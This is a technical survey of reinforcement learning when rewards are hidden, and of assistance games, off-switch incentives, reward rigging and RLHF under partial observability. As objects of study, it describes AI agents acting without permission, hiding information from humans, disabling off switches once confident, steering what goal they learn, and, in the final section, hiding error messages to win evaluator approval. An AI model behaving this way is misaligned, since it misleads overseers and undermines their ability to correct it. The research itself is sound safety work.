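*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that has to learn its task from scratch. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to observe the reward at a fixed cost. Rewards it does not observe still count towards its total. A clinical trial works like this if the reward is the patient's health and measuring it requires an expensive test.

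In the simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly from a few options with unknown average rewards. The best strategy is to observe the rewards for a while and then stop observing for good. If observing is not worthwhile now, it will not be worthwhile at the next step either, because the agent will know no more than before and will have less time to use what it learns.

With hidden rewards, worst-case regret in this problem grows in proportion to *n*^(2/3) over *n* steps, compared with *n*^(1/2) when the agent can observe rewards without a penalty. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million steps. The extra regret comes from options that are almost equally good. If two options differ by 0.01, an agent that sees its rewards loses 0.01 each time it tries the worse one. If each observation carries a penalty of 2, the agent loses at least 200 times as much comparing them.

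Deciding when to stop paying is also difficult. One more reward rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that considers only the next look will value it at close to zero and stop too soon, as with the pair of 60% checks. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many looks in a row it would take to change which option looks best. The agent pays only if those looks would cost less in total than some multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In tests over 10,000 steps, this rule never quite beat the other algorithms, but it performed more consistently when the cost of a look changed.

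In tasks with several states, the agent also has to choose where to look. Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing the reward for an action *a* in a state *s* by comparing an agent that knows it with one that does not. The number of times to pay for that reward is then

$$N(s,a)=\frac{k\times E\times \mathrm{VOI}(s,a)}{c}$$

where *E* is the number of episodes left, *c* is the cost of a look and *k* sets how eager the agent is to look. With *k* = 1, 1,000 episodes left, a value of 0.02 per episode and a cost of 10, the agent should look twice.

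Some rewards are never worth the penalty for observing them. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing its value cannot affect any choice. In one of the test environments, a long corridor splits in two at the end, and only the last two states are worth checking. The agent can learn the layout without penalty, so it sometimes does best to explore first and then decide which rewards to observe. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, build on this by treating what the agent knows about rewards as part of the state it plans over.

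In related problems, the agent cannot always observe the state. Reisinger and Tam (2023), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, consider a doctor who must pay for a test to learn a patient's condition and cannot change the treatment without one. The reward accumulates between tests, but the doctor does not see it. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, study a problem in which each action has its own probability of revealing the state.

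### Monitored decision processes

Krueger and colleagues assume that the agent sees the reward whenever it pays. Often an agent can't simply buy feedback, because a supervisor is out or a sensor is broken. To cover these cases, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, divide the agent's surroundings into two parts. The environment contains the task and produces a reward *r*ᴱ at every step. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward. It has its own states and actions, and its own reward *r*ᴹ, which is often a cost. The agent receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable". Its aim is to maximize

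$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}\big(r^{E}_t+r^{M}_t\big)$$

where *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The true reward *r*ᴱ counts in this sum whether or not the agent sees it.

Parisi and colleagues use the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The owner gives no feedback, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner were home. Treating the feedback as delayed doesn't work, since the water may dry before the owner returns. Because the monitor is separate from the environment, the robot can learn that the owner's absence changes the feedback it gets but not how well it has done.

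⊥ is not a number, so a learning algorithm needs some way to handle it. Treating it as 0 is dangerous because this can hide losses. Suppose an agent moves between three places in a row, A, B and C. Going from B to A gives a reward of −10 and coming back gives 2, while a round trip from B to C gives 0 in total. If the agent can turn monitoring off on the way to A and on for the way back, the round trip to A appears to give 2 and so looks better than the trip to C, although its true total is −8.

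Parisi and colleagues compared several treatments on three versions of a small grid, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. Two versions also had penalty squares with a reward of −10. Each step with monitoring on reduced the agent's reward by 0.2. In the hardest version, the agent had to press a button in the environment to turn monitoring on or off.

| How the agent treats ⊥ | What it learned |
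|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | To walk over penalty squares unmonitored and turn monitoring on to collect the goal reward |
| Learns nothing from that step | To rely on monitoring, with random moves when the button is off |
| Learns separate values for the task and the monitor, then adds them | The best policy without the button, but it got stuck against a wall with it |
| Learns separate values and puts the task first | The best policy without the button, but it never turned monitoring off |
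| Predicts the reward from those it has seen | The best policy in every version |

The successful agent keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each action in each state of the environment. When it receives ⊥ instead of a reward, it uses this average. Parisi and colleagues prove that the method leads to the best policy under three conditions: the agent can keep returning to every state, it can see each reward in at least some circumstances, and the monitor never reports a false reward. Still, when the rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

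### Why optimism fails

The proof also assumes that the agent keeps trying everything, which common exploration methods don't ensure when rewards are hidden. Many of these methods rely on optimism, meaning that the agent assumes anything it hasn't tried is very good, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is lower than expected.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example where this fails. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, next to a small coin. A large coin, worth much more, lies at the far right. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which reduces its total reward. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins. It takes the small coin without pressing the button and sees no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate. It then keeps returning to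 the small coin because it is nearer. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can discover this only by pressing the button first.

Their solution keeps exploration separate from the agent's estimates of reward. At each step *t*, the agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, say *N* times. If log *t*/*N* is above a threshold, it heads for that combination, and otherwise it does what currently seems best. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 1,000 unless it has tried every combination at least 7 times, and by step one million this minimum has risen to only 14. It therefore never stops exploring, but explores less and less often. It learns how to reach a combination from whether it got there, which it can always observe. In their tests, only this method found the best policy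 in the vast majority of runs with every environment and monitor.

### Planning which rewards to see

The 2024 algorithm treats all combinations alike, even those whose rewards the agent can never see. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), the agent builds a model of both the environment and the monitor and uses it to plan how to make rewards visible.

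The agent begins with ordinary optimism. It estimates each reward from experience, then adds a bonus for everything it is unsure about:

$$\tilde r=\bar r^{E}+\bar r^{M}+\frac{\beta^{E}}{\sqrt{N^{E}}}+\frac{\beta^{M}}{\sqrt{N^{M}}}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The first two terms are the agent's average rewards so far from the environment and the monitor. The bonuses are for uncertainty about the environment's reward, the monitor's reward and what will happen next, and each shrinks as the relevant count grows. The count *N*ᴱ includes only the times the agent saw the environment's reward. If a reward is never visible, *N*ᴱ never grows and the bonus never shrinks, so the agent would keep seeking that reward forever.

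To prevent this, Kazemipour and colleagues make the agent assume that any reward it has never seen is as low as possible. But the agent may then avoid rewards that it could see with a little more effort. So in some episodes, they have the agent ignore the task and try to observe rewards it has not yet seen. In the remaining episodes, it tries to maximize reward using its cautious estimates.

During the observing episodes, the agent is optimistic about its chance of seeing a reward instead of about the reward itself. If it has tried something *n* times and seen nothing, it takes the highest probability that is still plausible, which is

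$$1-e^{-\beta/n}$$

where *β* here sets how sure the agent wants to be. With *β* = 3, this is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent gradually loses interest in rewards that it may never be able to see. In practice, the number of observing episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

If some rewards are never visible, many different environments fit everything the agent could observe, and no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy for the real one. Kazemipour and colleagues aim instead for the policy that would be best if every such reward had its lowest possible value. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the agent comes within *ε* of this standard at all but roughly

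$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^{3}(1-\gamma)^{5}\rho}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on *δ*. Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, *H* is the longest possible episode, and *ρ* is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor works 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times higher. Kazemipour and colleagues also show, in a simpler setting, that this dependence on *ρ* is essentially unavoidable. The guarantee requires settings that would be impractical, such as doing all the observing at the start, so in their experiments they tuned the algorithm by hand for each environment.

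The main experiment used a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Some squares also had a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. As before, the agent had to press a button to turn monitoring on, which reduced its reward by 0.2 per step. With the new algorithm, the agent learned to reach the treasure while avoiding the snake and the hidden penalties. The agent using the 2024 algorithm kept walking onto the hidden penalties because it never corrected its random initial estimates of them, although Kazemipour and colleagues note that starting with pessimistic estimates would fix this.

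When the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, the new algorithm learned more slowly but still found the right policy. It needed about 30% fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor worked. It did better than the 2024 algorithm on 43 of 48 other test problems and about equally well on the other five. All of these were small worlds in which the agent could count how often it had tried each action in each state.

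Caution helped in the main experiment because the squares whose rewards the agent could never see were bad. Kazemipour and colleagues also describe a case where caution may be a mistake. Going up leads to gold bars, right to a snake, and left to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which is on the left. It will always take the gold, even if the treasure is there. With the same rewards as in the experiment, an agent that was 95% sure of the treasure would expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 from going left, compared with 0.1 from the gold.

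An agent that assumes the worst ignores the probabilities that allowed it to act on an unobservable goal. For example, a spacecraft customer who did this would assume that the name was missing whichever company they hired, so they would keep their money. Assuming the worst makes more sense for an agent that has no good reason to believe one thing rather than another about what it cannot see.

### Extending what the agent has seen

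An agent often does have some reason, because the rewards it can't see resemble ones it can. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards, so that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a room of 100 squares. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for overwatering and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible states, far too many to keep a separate average for each.

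In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. Plants on both sides needed the same treatment, and the robot watered those on the right almost as well as those on the left. The task is still unsolvable in principle, because the plants on the right might have needed different treatment and the robot would never have found out.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. Cacti looked different from the other plants in the robot's input, but the robot watered them about as often. It had never seen a penalty for watering a cactus, and its network had treated "plant" as the relevant category. The rewards the robot had seen fitted "water plants" and "water plants that aren't cacti" equally well, which is the same kind of problem that arose with carbon-14.

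To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. When the networks give different values for a reward, the robot probably lacks the evidence to predict it. The method repeatedly draws ten of the networks and improves the robot's policy according to the five, or only the one, that score it lowest. In this experiment, the robot could see its rewards for ordinary plants and cacti in the left half, while the right half also contained unfamiliar plants.

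With a single network, the robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, more than it watered the ordinary plants on the left. This plant's code was the exact opposite of a cactus's, so the network may have treated it as even more worth watering than an ordinary plant. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, while watering ordinary plants 16–30% more. But they also watered the other unfamiliar plants less or not at all, and a cautious robot would let a new plant die if it needed water.

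This method detects only mistakes that the networks do not share. In the earlier experiment, the robot had seen nothing to suggest that any plant should stay dry. If all 500 networks had learned from that evidence to water anything that looked like a plant, they would have agreed about the cacti, and the robot would have had no reason to be careful.

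## Acting while uncertain about the goal itself

The designers of the plant-watering robot knew that cacti should stay dry, but nobody told the robot. An agent may be able to learn its goal from what a person who knows more about that goal does, writes or allows. One approach to designing AI systems therefore treats the true reward function as a latent variable. The agent assigns a probability to each reward function the person might have, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It always aims to do well by the person's reward function, even as its beliefs about that function change.

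### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behavior to work out which reward function they are maximizing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with giving a robot a reward function learned this way. A robot that saw someone make coffee every morning would aim to have coffee itself, when it should aim for the person to have coffee. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, but someone teaching a robot might stop to show it where the spare coffee is.

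Their alternative is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Researchers call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or, more generally, an assistance game. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for how the world changes after each pair of actions. It also has a set of possible reward parameters *θ*, probabilities for the starting state and *θ*, and a discount factor. Both players receive the same reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), where *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, but only the human knows *θ*. When the robot sees the human act, it updates its belief *b* to

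$$b'(\theta)=\frac{\pi^{H}(a^{H}\mid s,b;\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi^{H}(a^{H}\mid s,b;\theta')\,b(\theta')}$$

Here *π*ᴴ is the robot's model of how a person with each possible goal would act. The update is like the one in a POMDP, except that the hidden state is the goal and the person's action is the observation.

In one example, a paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. At the start, every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects the human to make two staples if *θ* is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the human makes two staples, the robot concludes that *θ* is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, compared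 with 50 for 50 of each, so the robot makes 90 staples.

The human can do better by teaching the robot. If *θ* is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, and a robot that saw this would make 90 more, worth 45.9. Making one of each is worth only 1, but the robot can infer from this that the human values both about equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92.

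Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people guiding a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that only maximized reward. It learned best when it expected the human to be somewhat imperfect. If it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not indicate the right one.

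The robot's current belief about *θ* is all it needs to remember about the human's past actions. This turns the game into a POMDP, though often a very large one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. A more practical difficulty is that the best joint strategy assumes the human and robot can agree on it in advance.

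### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function themselves instead of letting the robot infer it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should treat this function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. Designers usually choose a reward that leads to good behavior in the situations they have in mind, so it may give no evidence of what they would want in other situations.

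Suppose the reward for a journey is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and the amount of grass the robot drives over. Write *w* for the true weights, *w̃* for the weights the designer wrote, and *M̃* for the world the designer had in mind. The robot's belief about the true weights is

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The vector *φ̃* is the average of the features of the robot's journeys when it follows the written reward in the designer's world. *w*ᵀ*φ̃* measures how good that behavior would be if *w* were the true weights. *β* is higher for a more skilled designer, and *Z̃*(*w*) sums the exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

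For example, suppose the designer's world has a dirt road and a shortcut across grass. If the designer minds the robot driving on grass, taking the road is worth 1 and the shortcut 0. If not, the values are reversed. The designer can write a reward that sends the robot along the road or one that sends it across the grass, and chooses the first. With *β* = 2, a designer who minds would choose it with probability *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or about 88%, and one who doesn't mind would choose it about 12% of the time. If the robot was 50% confident beforehand that the designer minds, it is now about 88% confident.

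Now the robot comes to some lava, which the designer's world did not contain. A designer who wants the robot to avoid lava would have written the same reward as one who doesn't care, so the written reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. If the robot gives a 50% chance that crossing carries a penalty of 10, and crossing would otherwise gain 2 in reward, then crossing has an expected value of 2 − 5 = −3 and the robot should go around. A robot that took the written reward literally would assign lava no penalty and cross it.

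Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with cautious planning in simulated worlds of this kind. Their robot avoided the lava even without a lava detector. They also describe a world in which two sensors' readings about the target always matched during design but later differed in some places. A robot that took its goal literally went to a place that only one sensor identified as the target, while theirs went where both readings matched.

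The hardest part to compute is *Z̃*, because the robot has to work out how it would behave under every reward the designer might have written. One approximation is to pretend that the designer demonstrated the behavior *β* times, then apply inverse reinforcement learning. The method also requires the robot to consider the right possibilities, so it would have helped with the cacti only if the robot had already thought that some plants might need different treatment.

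### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, a robot can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

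Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. If the human knows which is true and chooses correctly, the robot's options are worth

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot should wait, because the human's decision gives it information about the goal. The gain of 6 is the value of that information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

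This depends on the human's choice being connected to the action's value. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*, so the robot should switch itself off if *e* is above 3/7, or about 43%. A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting immediately is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it will act without waiting if the human makes mistakes more than about 2% of the time.

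Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,E[\dot\pi^{H}]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly the human's approval depends on the action's value. The second is the size of the robot's best guess multiplied by the probability that the human overrules it. In one example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several models of imperfect human choice. In each, the robot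 keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

In simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less certain than the evidence justified, so that it would defer more, made it less useful. This was especially true when it had many actions to choose from, because it was more likely to propose the wrong one.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

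The human in the original game knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth

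| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code might be modern, and a human with version 2.0 should agree. The average value is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best strategy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The human answers as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, so the average rises to 7/4. The assistant therefore runs legacy code without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

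Garber and colleagues prove that if either player's observations add nothing to what the other knows, the better-informed player can make every decision. It might seem to follow that informing the human would make the assistant defer more, but it can have the opposite effect. In another example, version 1 is divided into 1.0 and 1.1, and the code is of type A or type B:

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
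|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit, the assistant should always ask, and the average value is 1. If the human sees the full version number, they can approve type B code on 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0. The assistant should then ask about type B code and run type A code without asking, which raises the average value to 4/3. The human is better off but makes fewer of the decisions.

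The assistant could always defer to the human if it could tell them everything it had observed. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding just one message to those the assistant can send makes it go from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues argue that these strategies are a concern even though they give the best results for the human, because the payoffs may leave out some of what the human cares about. In that case, acting without permission to maximize them could do harm. The model also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoffs and that the game lasts only one round.

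### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide information

An assistant may also be able to control what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines when an assistant that shares the human's goal would show them less. The paper defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if adding random noise to it could produce the other, whatever the state of the world.

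Sometimes the best assistant instead gives the human more information. In one example, it installs software that the human needs for an experiment, and the installation works half the time. The experiment is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a report, the human should not run the experiment, because its average value is −0.5. The assistant turns on error logging so that the human can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did. This raises the average value from 0, for never running the experiment, to 0.5.

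Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere. The first is that it may have information it can't communicate directly. Suppose a human has to choose from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other programs on the computer. If it can't send messages, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list. This hides the fact that those versions are available, but a human who knows the assistant's policy learns that every version still on the list is compatible.

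For this reason, Emmons and colleagues also define interference for a whole policy, taking into account what the human can infer from knowing that policy. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies without this kind of interference. If the assistant has no private information, or can tell the human everything it knows, there is also always a best pair without interfering actions. These results assume that the human can read and understand whatever the assistant sends, but doing so takes time and may not be possible.

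The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers that are both best for ordinary calculations, and the assistant will later have to choose between a computer like these and one designed for graphics. It could make one of the human's options look like a graphics computer and see which the human picks. It has no reason to do this if the assistant and the human can communicate freely, or if the human uses their choice to send a signal.

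Finally, the human may make better decisions with less information. In one example, a human has to choose between two settings, a wrong one worth 0 and a right one equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual lists the exact values, while a summary identifies only the right setting, which is worth 4 on average. The human picks an option worth *u* over one worth 0 with probability *e*ᵘ/(*e*ᵘ + 1), and so makes more mistakes when the difference is small. On average, they get 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 with the summary and (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999)/2 = 3.86 with the manual. The assistant should show the summary, although neither player has private information.

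Emmons and colleagues tested these trade-offs in a simulated game with five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The simulated human saw the first number for each product, the assistant saw the second for some, and the assistant could hide products from the human. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounted to choosing for them. Hiding too many became harmful as the human's choices improved, because it kept the human from using what they knew. An assistant with no private information did worse with each product it hid, and one with more private information had reason to hide more. The simulation used a simple formula for human choice, so it does not measure how much hiding would help real people.

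### When the agent has nothing left to learn

A common objection to this approach is that the agent will stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In the off-switch example, the advantage of waiting for a perfectly informed human is 6 when the robot is 60% sure the action is good. At 99% it is only 0.2, so the robot would not wait if the delay reduced the payoff by 0.5.

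One reply is that a robot that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may have reason to keep listening, because the human may know facts about the world that it doesn't. But they also point out that the human is the only source of information about the goal in their game. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself. This kind of robot defers only while the human can tell it something useful enough to justify asking. That may be acceptable if the robot's confidence is justified, but people want an off switch largely for cases where the robot is wrongly confident.

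### Wrong assumptions about people

A robot can become confident in the wrong goal if its starting probabilities or its model of human choice is wrong. If it gives the true goal a probability of zero, the update rule will keep that probability at zero whatever the human does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot can be impossible to correct even when it considers the true goal possible.

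In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. One possible shape needs the next block at the side. The other needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, so it expects this move every time from someone who wants the first shape and half the time from someone who wants the second. If it gave the first shape a probability of *b* before the move, it now gives it

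$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below 1/2 whenever *b* is below 1/3, so a robot that was more than two-thirds sure of the second shape will put the next block on top and complete that shape. If the human had put a block on top instead, the robot would have added the one at the side, so the human cannot stop it from completing the shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot read the human's moves as attempts to teach. Someone who wanted the second shape could have shown this by putting a block on top, so a block at the side indicates the first shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best joint strategy in games where every goal can have its own distinguishing move. Critics of such methods worry that the robot will misread people who are not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the method still makes the robot more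 responsive to what people do.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if some of a person's values cannot be traded off against each other, the person has no utility function, so uncertainty about which one they have is the wrong kind of uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* partly answers this objection by including people who score options on several separate scales. In that case, the robot still keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain, but this doesn't settle what the robot should do when the scales conflict.

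### Steering what it learns

An agent that pursues its goal while still learning it may try to learn a goal that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, gives the example of a child who will become whatever the first parent they ask recommends. The child gets a reward of 10 for being a banker if that is their goal, and 1 for being a doctor if that is their goal. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", they will ask the mother, which means they are choosing their goal rather than learning it.

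A learning process gives each reward function *R* a probability *P*(*R* | *h*) after a complete history *h* of actions and observations. The average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, is *e*(*h*). The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of *e*(*h*),

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy *π*. This means that the agent cannot expect to push what it learns in any particular direction. A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, as in the work of Everitt and colleagues, so that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The child's beliefs about the parents determine which conditions hold:

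| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but could say either | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal so that it wants its own side to lose. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

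A riggable process can also make an agent accept a loss under every goal it might have. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 they would get as a doctor. In a simulated version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided asking them and went for the banker's money while its goal was still officially undecided. It earned 4.9 by its own accounting but −0.1 by the doctor's reward.

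Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what would have happened under a fixed policy, a remedy Everitt and colleagues also discuss. For example, the agent could maximize the reward function that people would have written down if they had never turned the agent on. In the simulation, such an agent went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9. But designers have to specify a lot in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

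An ideal assistance game avoids the problem because the goal, *θ*, is fixed before the game begins and the robot treats human behavior only as evidence about it. The problem returns if a designer defines the goal as whatever the human says at the end.

### Means mistaken for ends

People's choices and stated rewards also mix what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

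Even a small confusion between the two can be disastrous. In the main example, an agent moves between three states. The first gives no reward, and the agent usually has to wait there a long time before it can leave. The second gives a reward of −1 per step but leads to the third, which gives a large reward and then returns the agent to the start. Suppose the chance of leaving the first state is 1% per step and the large reward is 103. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 103 − 1 = 102, or 1 per step.

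Suppose the learned reward gives the second state +5 instead of −1, because people value getting there. Under the learned reward, going around the cycle earns (103 + 5)/102, or about 1.06, per step, while staying in the second state earns 5 per step. The agent stays there forever and loses 1 per step by the true reward, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues also show how this error can arise when an agent learns from human comparisons. People may judge a short piece of behavior partly by the future they expect to follow. A standard learning method that ignores this can treat the expected future as part of the immediate reward. In the extreme case, where people compare single steps, the learned reward is the long-run value of each state plus a constant.

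An agent with a better model of human choice could try to separate means from ends, but Marklund and colleagues doubt it could do so perfectly. They prove that slightly confusing the two can cause severe harm, but only in the three-state example. They expect similar trouble where the states people value most are hard to revisit and an agent can easily stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards them.

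## Training on feedback from evaluators who cannot see the target

People who compare examples of an AI system's behavior can misjudge them because they may not have seen everything the system did, which is a simpler problem than confusing means with ends. Companies use these comparisons to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators choose the better of two responses, and a program learns a reward function from many of these choices. Further training then adjusts the chatbot to get as much of this reward as possible. But a chatbot may search the web or run software before it answers, and the evaluator may see only the answer.

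### How a failure can look like a success

The standard theory of RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything. Write *G*(*s*) for the return of a sequence of states *s*, meaning the total reward the evaluator would give it with full knowledge. The theory says that an evaluator prefers *s* to another sequence *s′* with probability

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))}}$$

where *β* is higher for an evaluator who makes fewer mistakes. With *β* = 1 and a difference of 1 between the returns, they choose the better sequence 73% of the time. Given enough comparisons, a program can work backwards from these frequencies to the differences in return, which is all it needs to find the best policy.

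Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what happens when the evaluator sees only some observations *o*(*s*). The evaluator then has a belief *B*, which gives a probability for each sequence that could have produced those observations, and judges by the average:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

If the program still assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it learns *G*_obs instead of *G*.

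Suppose an assistant tries to install a program, with success worth +1 and failure worth −1. The installation fails, and the assistant hides the error message. The evaluator sees no error and thinks there is a 70% chance that the installation succeeded. The true return is −1, but the evaluator estimates it as 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. If the assistant had left the error visible, the evaluator would have estimated −1. With *β* = 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one about 80% of the time, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

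The evaluator's 70% might be a sensible guess about assistants in general, but it stays the same even as this assistant learns to hide every error, which makes the absence of an error message weaker evidence of success. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average. The spacecraft customer was in this position if they remembered that everyone gets a photograph, but evaluators rarely are, because the assistant's policy keeps changing during training.

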